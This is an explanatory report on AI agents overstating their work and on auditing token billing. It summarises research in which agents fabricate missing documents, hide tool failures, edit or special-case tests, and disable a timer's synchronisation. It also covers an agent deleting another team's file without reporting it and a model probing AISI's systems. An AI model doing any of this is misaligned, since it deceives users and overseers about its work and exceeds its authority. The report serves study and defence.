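| Answer a question from a file | The file is unreadable, but a similarly named one is readable | Using the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% | 2.5% and 90% |
| Download a document and use it | There is no download tool | Not mentioning the failed download | 72.1% | 30% and 97.5% |
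| Download a document and use it | The document does not exist | Not mentioning the failed download | 60.7% | 0% and 82.5% |

In the two download tasks, some agents wrote the missing document themselves, saved it under the requested name and presented it as the download. This happened in 22.3% of runs without a download tool and in 45% of runs where the document did not exist. The fakes included medical records and policy reports, which the agents then analysed as if they were genuine. The closest expense fraud is the hotel bill made on a home computer. Guo and colleagues did not count a made-up file as deceptive if it contained any hint that it was synthetic. GPT-5 also often made up files, but it labelled them as synthetic.

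The logs often contained evidence of failure. In one medical task, an agent searched for a dose of the drug Xarelto, and its log recorded that it found none. Its report still gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

A single model's rate on each type of task is imprecise because it is based on only 40 tasks. A rate of 62.5%, for example, is 25 tasks out of 40 and has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The rates also describe agents of 2025, because newer models have since superseded all the ones tested. Besides GPT-5, Guo and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5, two versions of DeepSeek V3.1 and two Qwen3 models.

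### Giving the agent a way to admit failure

Many of the file-reading tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one choice from a list. An agent that follows the format has nowhere to mention a broken tool, like an employee whose expense form has no space for remarks. Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models that had often left failures unmentioned. The share of unmentioned failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for a DeepSeek model, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. The format therefore explains part of the problem, but all three models still failed to mention about half or more of their failures.

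The researchers also tried telling the same models not to guess or simulate results and to report anything that went wrong:

| Model | Rate without the instruction | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus | 63.8% | 25% |
| Kimi K2 | 83.3% | 50% |
| GLM-4.5 | 77.5% | 30% |

The instruction removed between 40% and 61% of the overstated reports and required almost no resources, though Guo and colleagues call these reductions limited. The instruction would be a poor control on its own, since the agents still hid between a quarter and a half of their failures.

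The International Conference on Machine Learning version of *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added a test of a dedicated tool for reporting failure. With the tool available, agents failed to mention that they could not read a file 25% of the time, down from 92.5%, and fabricated non-existent documents 27.5% of the time, down from 62.5%. Other reductions were smaller. Agents without a download tool still failed to mention the problem 87.5% of the time, down from 97.5%. Agents silently used a similarly named file 45% of the time, down from 52.5%. An agent that has found a substitute may no longer treat the task as a failure, and would then have no reason to use the tool.

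GPT-5's results were also uneven. When a document did not exist, it always said so, which Guo and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's training against deception. But when the download tool was missing, GPT-5 did not mention that the download had failed in 72.5% of runs, about the same as the average model. If training explains the first result, its effect did not carry over to a very similar task.

### Tests that only a cheat can pass

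Guo and colleagues needed a judge to decide whether each report was honest. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes the need for a judge by using coding tasks on which an agent can score only by breaking its instructions.

Programmers check code with tests, which are short programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected result. *ImpossibleBench* takes existing coding tasks and alters the tests so that they contradict the written description. In one task, a function has to count certain numbers between 10 and 20. The right answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The agent is told to follow the written description and, if a test is wrong, to stop and explain why, so an agent that passes the altered tests has cheated.

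The tasks include 103 programming puzzles and 349 repairs to real software, each in two versions. One version changes a single expected result. The other adds a test that contradicts an existing one, so that no ordinary program can pass both. GPT-5 cheated in 76% of the software repairs with a changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of the puzzles with a changed result.

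Some agents edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that recognised the tests. GPT-5 created an object that compared as equal to any piece of text, so it matched two different expected answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counted its own calls and returned a different result the second time.

Zhong and colleagues also measured how the working conditions affected cheating:

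- Instructions: on the contradictory puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest. The same strict wording left OpenAI's o3 at 33%. On software repairs, tightening the instructions reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.
- A way out: when agents could ask for human help and end the task, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory repairs fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.
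- Repeated attempts: allowing agents to resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate on these repairs from 33% to 38%.
- Access to the tests: hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but it also made agents worse at ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but not from writing code that recognised them.

Agents cheated more often on the altered versions of easy tasks than of hard ones, possibly because they needed to understand the software before they could find a way around its tests. This does not fit the simple explanation that agents cheat because a task is too difficult for them.

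### How far cheating overlaps with overstating

*ImpossibleBench* scores an agent's code, not its final report. An agent that edits a test and admits it in the report has cheated but has not overstated its work. Overstatement can also occur without any cheating on tests, such as when an agent reports a half-finished job as complete. An agent does both when it presents a cheat as a genuine solution. A passing test may create that impression even if the agent writes nothing false, because the reader assumes that the code works.

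The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared what models did with what they admitted. In its study *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), five models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted cybersecurity tasks under set rules, and another model searched their logs for violations. Each model made 475 attempts, and the cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). AISI treats its figures as minimums because the model searching the logs probably missed some cases.

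When AISI asked the models about their conduct, the models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some disclosed what they had done but said it was allowed. They may have been wrong about the rules, but they hid nothing from the person who asked. AISI's cheating rates therefore cannot be used to measure how often models overstate what they have completed, even though many of the cheats would have misled someone who saw only the result.

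Undetected cheating also inflates test scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so the honest success rate was 26.1%. An earlier study of cybersecurity tasks found cheating in only 3.4% of successful runs. The two studies used different models and methods, but Kouremetis's study audited all 1,518 logs individually, so closer checking could explain some of the gap.

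### The newest comparison between models

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing results from its tests of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and reports cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate in the comparison.

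Gray Swan's tracker counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring system, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one case, an agent had to free up space on storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report. The deletion counts as cheating, and the missing report also left the user with the false impression that the job had gone cleanly. An agent that deleted the same file and reported it would have the same cheating rate, so the rate is a poor guide to which agent's reports to trust.

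The rates are approximate, particularly for the best models. Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between these models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, including some whose models it ranks.

Agents that rarely cheat on ordinary tasks may cheat more on harder ones. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder variants. Simple changes to the test environment cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, which implies an original rate of about 6.5%. The changes did not make agents worse at the tasks. Both results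 indicate that a model's cheating rate depends heavily on the tasks and tools it is given.

The newer rates are not directly comparable with those from 2025, because Gray Swan's scenarios can be completed honestly and the tasks in *ImpossibleBench* cannot. Some of the drop from 54% for GPT-5 to 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra may be real progress, but the two models took very different tests.

### Cases from agents in real use

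Companies that develop AI publish a system card with most major models, a document that describes the model's abilities, risks and behaviour in testing. These cards are a main source for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models and has studied agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention:

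| Where METR found the incidents | Number | How they came to light |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 | METR staff quickly reviewed the cheating they had found and chose the most interesting cases |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | Anthropic published them, and an AI agent searching public documents for METR found them |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | OpenAI published them, and the same search found them |
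| Companies in METR's assessment | 2 | The companies disclosed them anonymously |

Of the 21 cases in Anthropic's cards, 13 involved Claude Mythos Preview, seven Claude Opus 4.7 and one Claude Opus 4.6. These cases were included because somebody thought them worth describing, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate of false completion reports. A card might contain more incidents because the model was worse, the search was more thorough or the company was more open. METR's list does not include the share of agents' activity that the companies had reviewed, and METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld more serious cases.

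METR scores each incident on overreach (how far an agent knowingly exceeded its authority) and deception (how it avoided detection or hid what it had done). Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its log, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. METR chose the cases partly because they were interesting, so the count of 25 is not a reliable measure of how often overreach and deception occur together.

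METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes more generally that, on hard tasks, agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR did not know of any agent that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The conclusion rests on METR's own tests as well as company records, so "routinely" describes agents' behavior on hard tasks rather than in everyday work.

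In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its coding agent Codex sometimes claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as changing code that did not exist (Nolan, 2026, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*). OpenAI warned that users might believe the agent had carried out critical steps when it had not. The case resembles Guo and colleagues' example of missing documents, but the admission quoted in Nolan's article includes neither a rate nor the share of Codex's work that OpenAI had checked.

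In other cases, users discovered the overstatement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan about someone who gave Anthropic's Claude Code 80 files to examine and repair. The agent supplied a full report saying it had finished all 80, but the user checked and found that it had opened only 11. The agent had overstated the amount of work it did, as in an inflated mileage claim, and a record of its tool calls would have shown this immediately. The story reached the public third-hand, and nobody knows how many similar reports users have accepted.

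Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, analysed nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions. She concluded that the tool had become lazy, with signs such as ending its reasoning early and choosing the easiest action over the best one. Anthropic blamed several programming problems, including an attempt to make the model more concise. Her audit is valuable because it covered a known number of sessions, but doing less work is overstated completion only if the agent's report hides it.

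The largest collection is less reliable. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. A language model sorted them, and the project presents them as unverified reports. Destructive actions account for 17.2% of incidents, faked measurements for 2.4% and tampering with tests for 1.2%. These shares may differ because users are more likely to notice deleted files than a quietly changed test. Like ACFE's case files, the collection describes in detail what people noticed but doesn't count the work they never checked.

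### Why tests and real use give such different numbers

Guo and colleagues' rates come from a benchmark in which every task contained an obstacle. Most ordinary tasks presumably do not, so the rates, which can look alarming next to a few dozen documented incidents, don't measure how often agents overstate their work in general.

Suppose that a share b of an agent's tasks run into an obstacle it cannot overcome, and that it reports a share u of those failures as successes. If it finishes the other tasks and reports them correctly, the share of its completion reports that are false is:

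bu / (1 − b + bu)

If u is 62.5%, the average rate for a broken file-reading tool, about 1.3% of completion reports are false when 2% of tasks are impossible, and about 21% are false when 30% are impossible. The same agent could therefore seem dependable on routine work and unreliable on difficult projects. The true share might be higher, because the calculation leaves out cases like the 80 files, where the agent could probably have done the work but stopped early.

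In real use, a company's records can understate how often an agent misreports its work. If an agent submits 1,000 completion reports and 13 are false, a company that fully checks a random 5% of the reports has about an even chance of finding none of the false ones. In that case, it could reasonably conclude from its records that the agent had never misled anyone.

People who design evaluations also choose what kind of opportunity an agent has to cheat. Real folders may seldom contain a file with a suspiciously convenient name, and contradictory tests are probably rarer in working software than in *ImpossibleBench*. But impossible tasks also arise by accident. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity task, which made it unsolvable. The model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, and set off a security alert.

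Most of these tests studied one agent at a time, but agents in real use may see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, those with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time and the others 2% of the time. A rate measured on isolated agents could therefore be much too low for a team that shares its files.

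### Why agents overstate their work

The main explanations for why agents overstate their work are honest error, strategic deception, and training that rewards apparent success. More than one may apply to the same agent. Strategic deception means the agent chooses a false report because it expects the reader to believe it and expects some benefit.

Changing one feature of a test at a time would help to separate them:

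| Change or comparison | Training rewards apparent success | Honest error | Strategic deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the failure impossible to overlook | Little change | Far fewer false reports | Little change |
| Offer an easy way to report failure | Fewer false reports if the agent has learned to use it | Little change, because the agent does not know it failed | Fewer false reports if admitting failure costs nothing |
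| Tell the agent that someone will check its log | Little change, unless training included such checks | Little change, unless it works more carefully | Fewer false reports, or more effort to hide the evidence |
| Look for finished tasks reported as unfinished | Few | Some, since errors can run both ways | Few, unless they bring a benefit |

Training may lead agents to overstate their work. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that developers must design training tasks carefully to stop models from settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Rewards also depend on what graders like. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders favoured longer answers because they looked more thorough. Long answers are expensive, so developers then pushed models to be concise, and in his view models pushed too far do less than users ask without saying so. Pressure to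 look thorough, combined with pressure to be concise, could plausibly produce an agent that opens 11 files and writes a full report on 80.

If training is responsible, agents of similar ability from different developers should behave differently. AISI found that cheating varied between models but showed no clear trend with capability, and concluded that training methods substantially shape the behaviour. The wide gaps in Gray Swan's tracker fit this too, but both comparisons are observational. A more direct test would be to train two copies of one model, rewarding only one for honestly reporting failure, and compare their reports on the same impossible tasks.

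Some cases are honest errors. Guo and colleagues point out that a broken tool often produces only a short message in the middle of a long log, with no instruction about how to respond. An agent could easily treat the message as a minor fault and carry on. But their logs suggest that error is not the whole explanation, since agents often recorded that they lacked the information and then supplied it anyway. The tool for reporting failure also helped, which suggests that agents had noticed their failures. But the tool may have reminded agents to look for problems, and an agent that records a problem can still lose track of it before writing the report.

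If agents merely get confused about what they have done, they should sometimes report finished work as unfinished. All five of Guo and colleagues' task types contain a failure, so they cannot reveal this mistake. A fairer test would also include tasks that the agent can finish, and count false reports of both success and failure.

Strategic deception is the hardest explanation to establish, because an agent's written reasoning is ambiguous. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes, often presenting the cheat as legitimate problem-solving. Zhong and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a database tool use new names for its settings. An altered test required the old names, and the agent satisfied it, saying that this kept the software compatible with older versions. Another Claude model, acting as a monitor, accepted this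 explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had invented it to justify the cheat or had misunderstood the task.

In some runs, AISI found that a model considered whether an action would count as cheating and then took it anyway. This rules out ignorance of the rule in those runs, but it does not show that the model meant to mislead anyone, because a model can knowingly break a rule without lying about it. In many other runs, the models wrote nothing about the cheat, so AISI does not consider written reasoning a reliable way to detect cheating.

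How agents respond to warnings is better evidence of strategy, since it does not depend on what they write. When Kouremetis's instructions listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure, much as the Ecuadorian firms moved their misreporting to a line the tax authority could not check. However, four models cheated more after receiving the anti-cheating instructions, which an agent weighing the penalty against the reward should not do. The instructions may have drawn those models' attention to methods they would not otherwise have tried.

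Strategic calculation also only partly explains the results of Vaid's experiments. Agents copied a teammate's cheat more often when it was labelled "accepted" than when it was labelled "rejected", so the prospect of success mattered. But most agents copied the rejected cheats too, even though they had just seen that the method did not work, which imitation explains better than strategy.

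## Misreported tokens, time and cost in AI systems

An agent that misreports its work may also misreport the resources it used. How much this matters depends on who measures them. An agent may guess its token use, but the runtime around it can keep an exact count. It may interfere with a timer that runs on the same machine as its code. A provider may bill for tokens that nobody else can count.

### Agents predict their own token use badly

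Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, asked coding agents to forecast how many tokens they would need for each of 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in public software projects. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, attempted every problem four times, which gave the researchers the actual token counts. In separate runs, the same agents could inspect the software and try out commands, but had to estimate the tokens needed for each stage of the job instead of producing a repair. Each model made three forecasts per problem.

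The forecasts were only loosely related to actual use. The highest correlation was 0.39 for the text a model writes (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 0.38 for the text it reads (Kimi K2). A correlation of 0.39 means that the forecasts account for about 15% of the variation between problems. All eight models underestimated their use, especially for the text they read. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, forecasting a job cost more than twice as much as doing it, but for GPT-5.2 it cost less than 6% as much.

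One likely reason for the low guesses is that an agent reads the same text many times, because the runtime sends the whole history of the job back to the model with every call. Suppose the first call contains 10,000 tokens and each of the next 49 calls adds 2,000. The model reads 2.95 million tokens over the 50 calls, but counting each piece of text once gives only 108,000. Providers usually give a large discount on text they have recently processed, yet rereading was still the largest cost in Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs. Bai and colleagues did not test whether agents overlook rereading when they make their estimates.

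Chance also limits how accurate any forecast could be. When the same agent attempted the same problem four times, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Experts' estimates of how long each repair would take a programmer did not reliably predict token use either. Of the repairs they expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average repair they expected to take over an hour.

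These forecasts look much more like error than deceit. The agent made them before doing the work, and the experiment gave it no reason to favour a low figure. That could change if customers began to choose agents by their quotes, because developers might then end up rewarding low quotes in training, even ones the agents would exceed.

### Why a meter makes the agent's word unnecessary

An agent's forecast competes with a cheaper source of information, which is the count of what it has already used. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, built a forecaster that sits outside the agent's model and learns from the records of completed jobs. After each call it adds the tokens used so far, S, to a new forecast of the remainder, R:

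forecast total = S + R

The forecast of the remainder accounts for the model rereading the history on each call. If a stretch of work adds g tokens to the history and n calls follow, the model reads n × g extra tokens across those calls. An agent that opens a 5,000-token file with 40 calls left adds 200,000 tokens to the total.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the forecaster on 11,712 runs by six models. On the software repairs with GPT-5.4, its average error before the job began was 144,000 tokens, barely better than the agent's 152,000. Once it could use the running count, its error fell to 80,000, against 126,000 for the agent. The pattern was similar across all the models and tasks. Before a job began, the forecaster was on average 2.2% worse than the best alternative method, but it was 27.8% better with updates after each call.

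Agents were also too confident. When asked at the start of a job for a range that should contain the true total 90% of the time, they gave ranges that contained it only 52.7% of the time, compared with 82% for the forecaster.

The runtime can record the token count returned with every call, so nobody needs a forecast once the job is done. Bai and colleagues took their true figures from such records. A customer who has them does not need to ask the agent what it used, just as an employer that books the flights does not need to ask the traveller what they cost. The runtime can also enforce a budget by refusing further calls. When Ouyang and colleagues replayed old runs, those under a budget that adjusted to the updated forecast used 21.3% fewer tokens than those under a fixed budget, and the same share finished.

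### When the agent can reach the timer

Time is harder to measure reliably if the agent writes the program being timed. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring software worked out the correct answer, ran o3's program, compared the results and recorded the time. The program found the scoring software's answer and returned it. It also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish. As a result, it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

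o3 did not state a false time. It made a measurement false that everyone would have taken for independent evidence, like an employee who winds the car's odometer forward before a colleague reads it. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether its plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. It could therefore recognise the cheat when somebody asked, though this does not establish that it weighed the question while writing the program.

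METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, counting all kinds of cheating. The rate was roughly 30% on a set of AI research tasks, more than 43 times as high, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suspects the rate was higher partly because the agent could read the whole scoring program on the research tasks. In another test, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It cheated in 14 of 20 attempts even when the instructions described the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences.

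METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, with more money for higher scores, and knows of only one who cheated the way the models do. In rare cases, people failed to start their clocks on time. This is ordinary timesheet fraud, and METR notes that having this easy way to cheat may have left people with less need for clever ones.

METR's staff looked for cheating by checking for suspiciously high scores, and a language model looked for it by reading the logs. In a comparison on an older Claude model, the score check led to three cheating runs and the language model found four, but both methods found only two of the same runs. These numbers are tiny, but they illustrate the benefit of using checkers that make different mistakes.

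### Sakana AI's speed-up claims

In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, announced that its "AI CUDA Engineer" could make programs for graphics processors run 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary versions. It soon had to withdraw the claim. In a statement added to Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said its system had found a flaw in the evaluation software that let it avoid the check for correct answers in some cases. Sakana AI apologised for the oversight and promised a revised paper. The company seems to have passed on its system's results in good faith, so a false claim reached the public without anyone lying.

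Later that year the company measured the effect of such flaws. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the standard test for this kind of work. The programs it produced were on average 3.13 times as fast as the originals, but 1.49 times as fast once the researchers excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Excluding those tasks may also have removed some real improvements. A few programs had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

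Lange and colleagues then built a stricter benchmark, which tests each program on varied inputs and times it in several ways. The system still achieved speed-ups of up to 2.5 times. Because it could make programs faster, its earlier results resemble an inflated expense claim, such as a taxi receipt altered from $10 to $40, more than a claim for an invented hotel stay.

The problem extended beyond one company and one test. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* covers GSO, a benchmark on which agents try to make existing software faster. On average, 30% of a model's solutions were cheats, and 18% of attempts cheated and still passed the tests for correct results. Those tests therefore caught only about two cheats in five. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, revises the benchmark Sakana AI had used, adding stronger tests and a guideline for judging whether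 a claimed speed is plausible. A reviewer can check a mileage claim the same way, since a report of 600 miles driven in one afternoon is a mistake or a false claim even if the paperwork is in order.

### Tokens that the customer pays for but never sees

A customer can time an agent with a clock the agent can't alter, but usually gets the token count from the provider. Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Providers charge for this text at the same rate as the answer, but they tend to withhold it or show only a summary, partly because competitors could use it to copy the model.

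*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the usage record for a single mathematics question put to OpenAI's o4-mini. The model produced 2,950 tokens, of which 326 were the answer and 2,624 were hidden reasoning. The customer could check only the answer tokens and had to trust the reported count for the other 89%.

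One evaluation of OpenAI's o3 on the reasoning test ARC-AGI used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772, and Wang and colleagues attribute more than 60% of that to hidden reasoning. If a provider had added 30% to the hidden tokens on a bill of that size, the customer would have paid more than $12,000 for tokens the model never generated and had no way to notice.

### One text, several token counts

Even a customer who can read all the text cannot tell from it how many tokens the model used. A model's vocabulary contains whole words, parts of words and single letters, so the model can build the same text in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and the customer would see the same word.

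Suppose the provider charges a price r per token and spends c to generate one. If the model generates n tokens and the provider reports m, its profit is:

rm − cn

Raising the reported token count increases the provider's income but not its costs, so the full price of every invented token is profit. Competition does not solve this problem, because a dishonest provider could advertise a price per token 20% below an honest rival's, report 25% more tokens, and collect the same sum for each answer while attracting the rival's customers with the lower price.

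One remedy would be to make providers publish the probability the model assigned to each token, so that odd ways of splitting a word stand out. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every text. But a dishonest provider does not need the longest split. Using a simple shortcut with a small Llama model, the researchers could add up to 11.2% to the bill when the settings allowed a wide choice of tokens, and up to 0.28% when they allowed a narrower one. Both settings made the model's choices more random than usual, as might be done for creative writing.

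The researchers propose charging by the character. They proved that if a bill is the sum of prices for individual tokens, only prices based on characters remove the incentive to misreport how the text was split into tokens. As with a fixed travel allowance, nobody would gain by lying. A provider that charges $10 per million tokens, with an average of four characters per token, could charge $2.50 per million characters and keep its average profit, though it would earn less on texts that take more tokens for the same number of characters. However, customers cannot count the characters in hidden reasoning, so they still could not check the largest part of many bills.

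This research shows that providers have an opportunity and a financial motive to overbill, but it doesn't document any provider doing so, and the dishonest providers in the experiments were simulated. A real provider would also have reasons to stay honest, since its engineers would have to keep the secret and exposure could cost it far more than it had earned from the extra tokens. But customers can infer very little from never having noticed an inflated bill, because a well-made one would look normal.

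### A statistical audit of visible text

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed an audit that can detect padded token counts from a fairly small number of answers. It requires a trusted auditor who has access to the model's probabilities, and it works like this:

1. The auditor sends the provider a randomly chosen question and receives an answer with a list of the tokens in it.
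2. The auditor runs the model on the same question several times, blocking any token that would make the text differ from the answer. Each run gives one way of splitting that text. By weighting the runs according to how likely the unrestricted model would be to produce them, the auditor estimates the average number of tokens the model uses for it.
3. The auditor subtracts this estimate from the reported number. The result, E, is the evidence from one answer.
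4. The auditor updates a running score, M, which starts at 1. The new score is M × (1 + λE), where λ is a small number that sets how strongly one answer can move the score.
5. If the score ever exceeds 1/α, the auditor accuses the provider. Here α is the risk of a false accusation that the auditor will accept, so a risk of 5% gives a threshold of 20.

If the provider is honest, counts above the estimate balance those below it on average, so E averages zero. The score is then a martingale, which behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game without borrowing. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, because a higher chance would mean that the game paid out more than $1 on average. The auditor can therefore check the score after every answer and stop at any time without raising the risk of a false accusation above 5%. This guarantee holds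 only if λ is small enough to keep the score from falling below zero.

A dishonest provider's score tends to grow. With λ at 0.07, the value the researchers used for a Llama model, an answer with two extra tokens raises the score by 14%. If every answer had two extra tokens, the score would pass 20 after 23 answers. With one extra token per answer, it would take 45. In practice the evidence varies from answer to answer, so an audit can take longer.

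In the experiments, simulated providers padded the answers of three small models by up to three tokens each. The audit caught them within about 70 answers. The researchers also ran 150 audits of an honest provider for each model and made no false accusations, which suggests the true risk of one is well below 5%.

An auditor can apply the method to old bills, so a provider cannot avoid detection by billing honestly only during the audit. Smaller padding takes longer to detect but costs the customer less. Access to the model is the harder condition to meet. Anyone can run an open model, but for a secret one the provider would have to agree or be compelled by law. Artola Velasco and colleagues point to a provision of the EU's AI Act that lets authorities demand the source code of high-risk systems in some circumstances. They have not tried the audit on a commercial provider. The audit also cannot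 cover hidden reasoning, because it works only on text the auditor can read.

### Estimating the hidden part of the bill

Wang and colleagues propose PALACE, an audit of bills for hidden reasoning. It compares a bill with what is typical, roughly as an experienced accountant checks a hotel claim against the usual prices in a familiar city. The provider releases a sample of questions and answers with the full reasoning behind them. The auditor trains a small language model on the sample to estimate the number of reasoning tokens from the question and answer alone. A sorting step first identifies the question's subject, such as mathematics or medicine, and selects a version of the estimator trained for that subject. The auditor then flags any bill that is too far from the estimate.

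The researchers trained and tested PALACE on open DeepSeek models, whose reasoning is public, so they knew the true counts. With one of the small models they used as an estimator, the results were:

| Subject | Estimates within 33% of the true count | Average error per answer | Error in the total for all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 88% | 18% | 5% |
| Mathematics | 64% | 36% | 7% |
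| Coding | 58% | 48% | 8% |
| Medicine | 60% | 34% | 17% |

The estimates are too rough to check a single answer. If the auditor flagged every bill more than 33% away from the estimate, it would flag about 36% of honest bills for mathematics and 42% of those for coding. For the o4-mini question, any estimate between about 1,760 and 3,490 tokens would have counted as correct.

Errors partly cancel out over many answers, so the method is more useful for checking a monthly bill than a single answer. Even then, a provider that added 5% to its coding charges would stay within the estimator's normal error. Wang and colleagues also have to assume that the provider's sample is genuine. A company with a secret model would supply the sample used to judge its own bills, and an auditor without access to the model could not easily verify that sample.

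### Proving a random sample of answers

A stronger approach is to make the provider prove that it did the computation. Because these proofs are slow, *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring them for only a small random sample of answers.

The provider first publishes a commitment to the model it claims to run. A commitment is a short code calculated from data that does not reveal the data but would no longer match if anyone changed it. With each answer, the provider also commits to the scores from which the model chose its tokens. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer and asks for a proof only after receiving the answer. The provider must then prove that the text and token count follow from those scores, and how far the scores are from those the claimed model would give in full precision. Small differences are normal because graphics processors round numbers, and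 not always in the same way. A cheaper model or much coarser rounding produces larger differences.

The sample can be small even if audits miss most of the false answers they check. Suppose the provider cheats on 10% of answers and a proof exposes only 1% of the false answers it covers. Each audit then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of detecting a false answer. By the usual sample-size formula, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of at least one detection, even for a service that handles billions of requests a day. If the provider cheated on only 1% of answers, the auditor would need about 30,000 audits.

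In tests on four open models, the method flagged at least 1.3% of the answers from a coarsely rounded version of the model and at least 42% of those from a smaller substitute. It flagged none of the answers from the model itself. The researchers had too few of these to measure the rate of false flags, so they extrapolated and estimated that it was below one in 100,000.

A single flag could still be a mistake, so Guo and colleagues suggest auditing 3,000 answers a day and rejecting the provider only if more than three raise a flag. An honest provider would exceed that limit on fewer than one day in ten million, while the provider in the example would exceed it on at least 30% of days. If each day's result is independent, the latter's chance of avoiding rejection for a month is about one in 44,000.

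Keeping the records slowed the service by no more than 1%. The proofs took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary answers, so 3,000 of them take as long as 1.2 to 2.7 million answers. For a service with a billion answers a day, this is less than 0.3% of the work.

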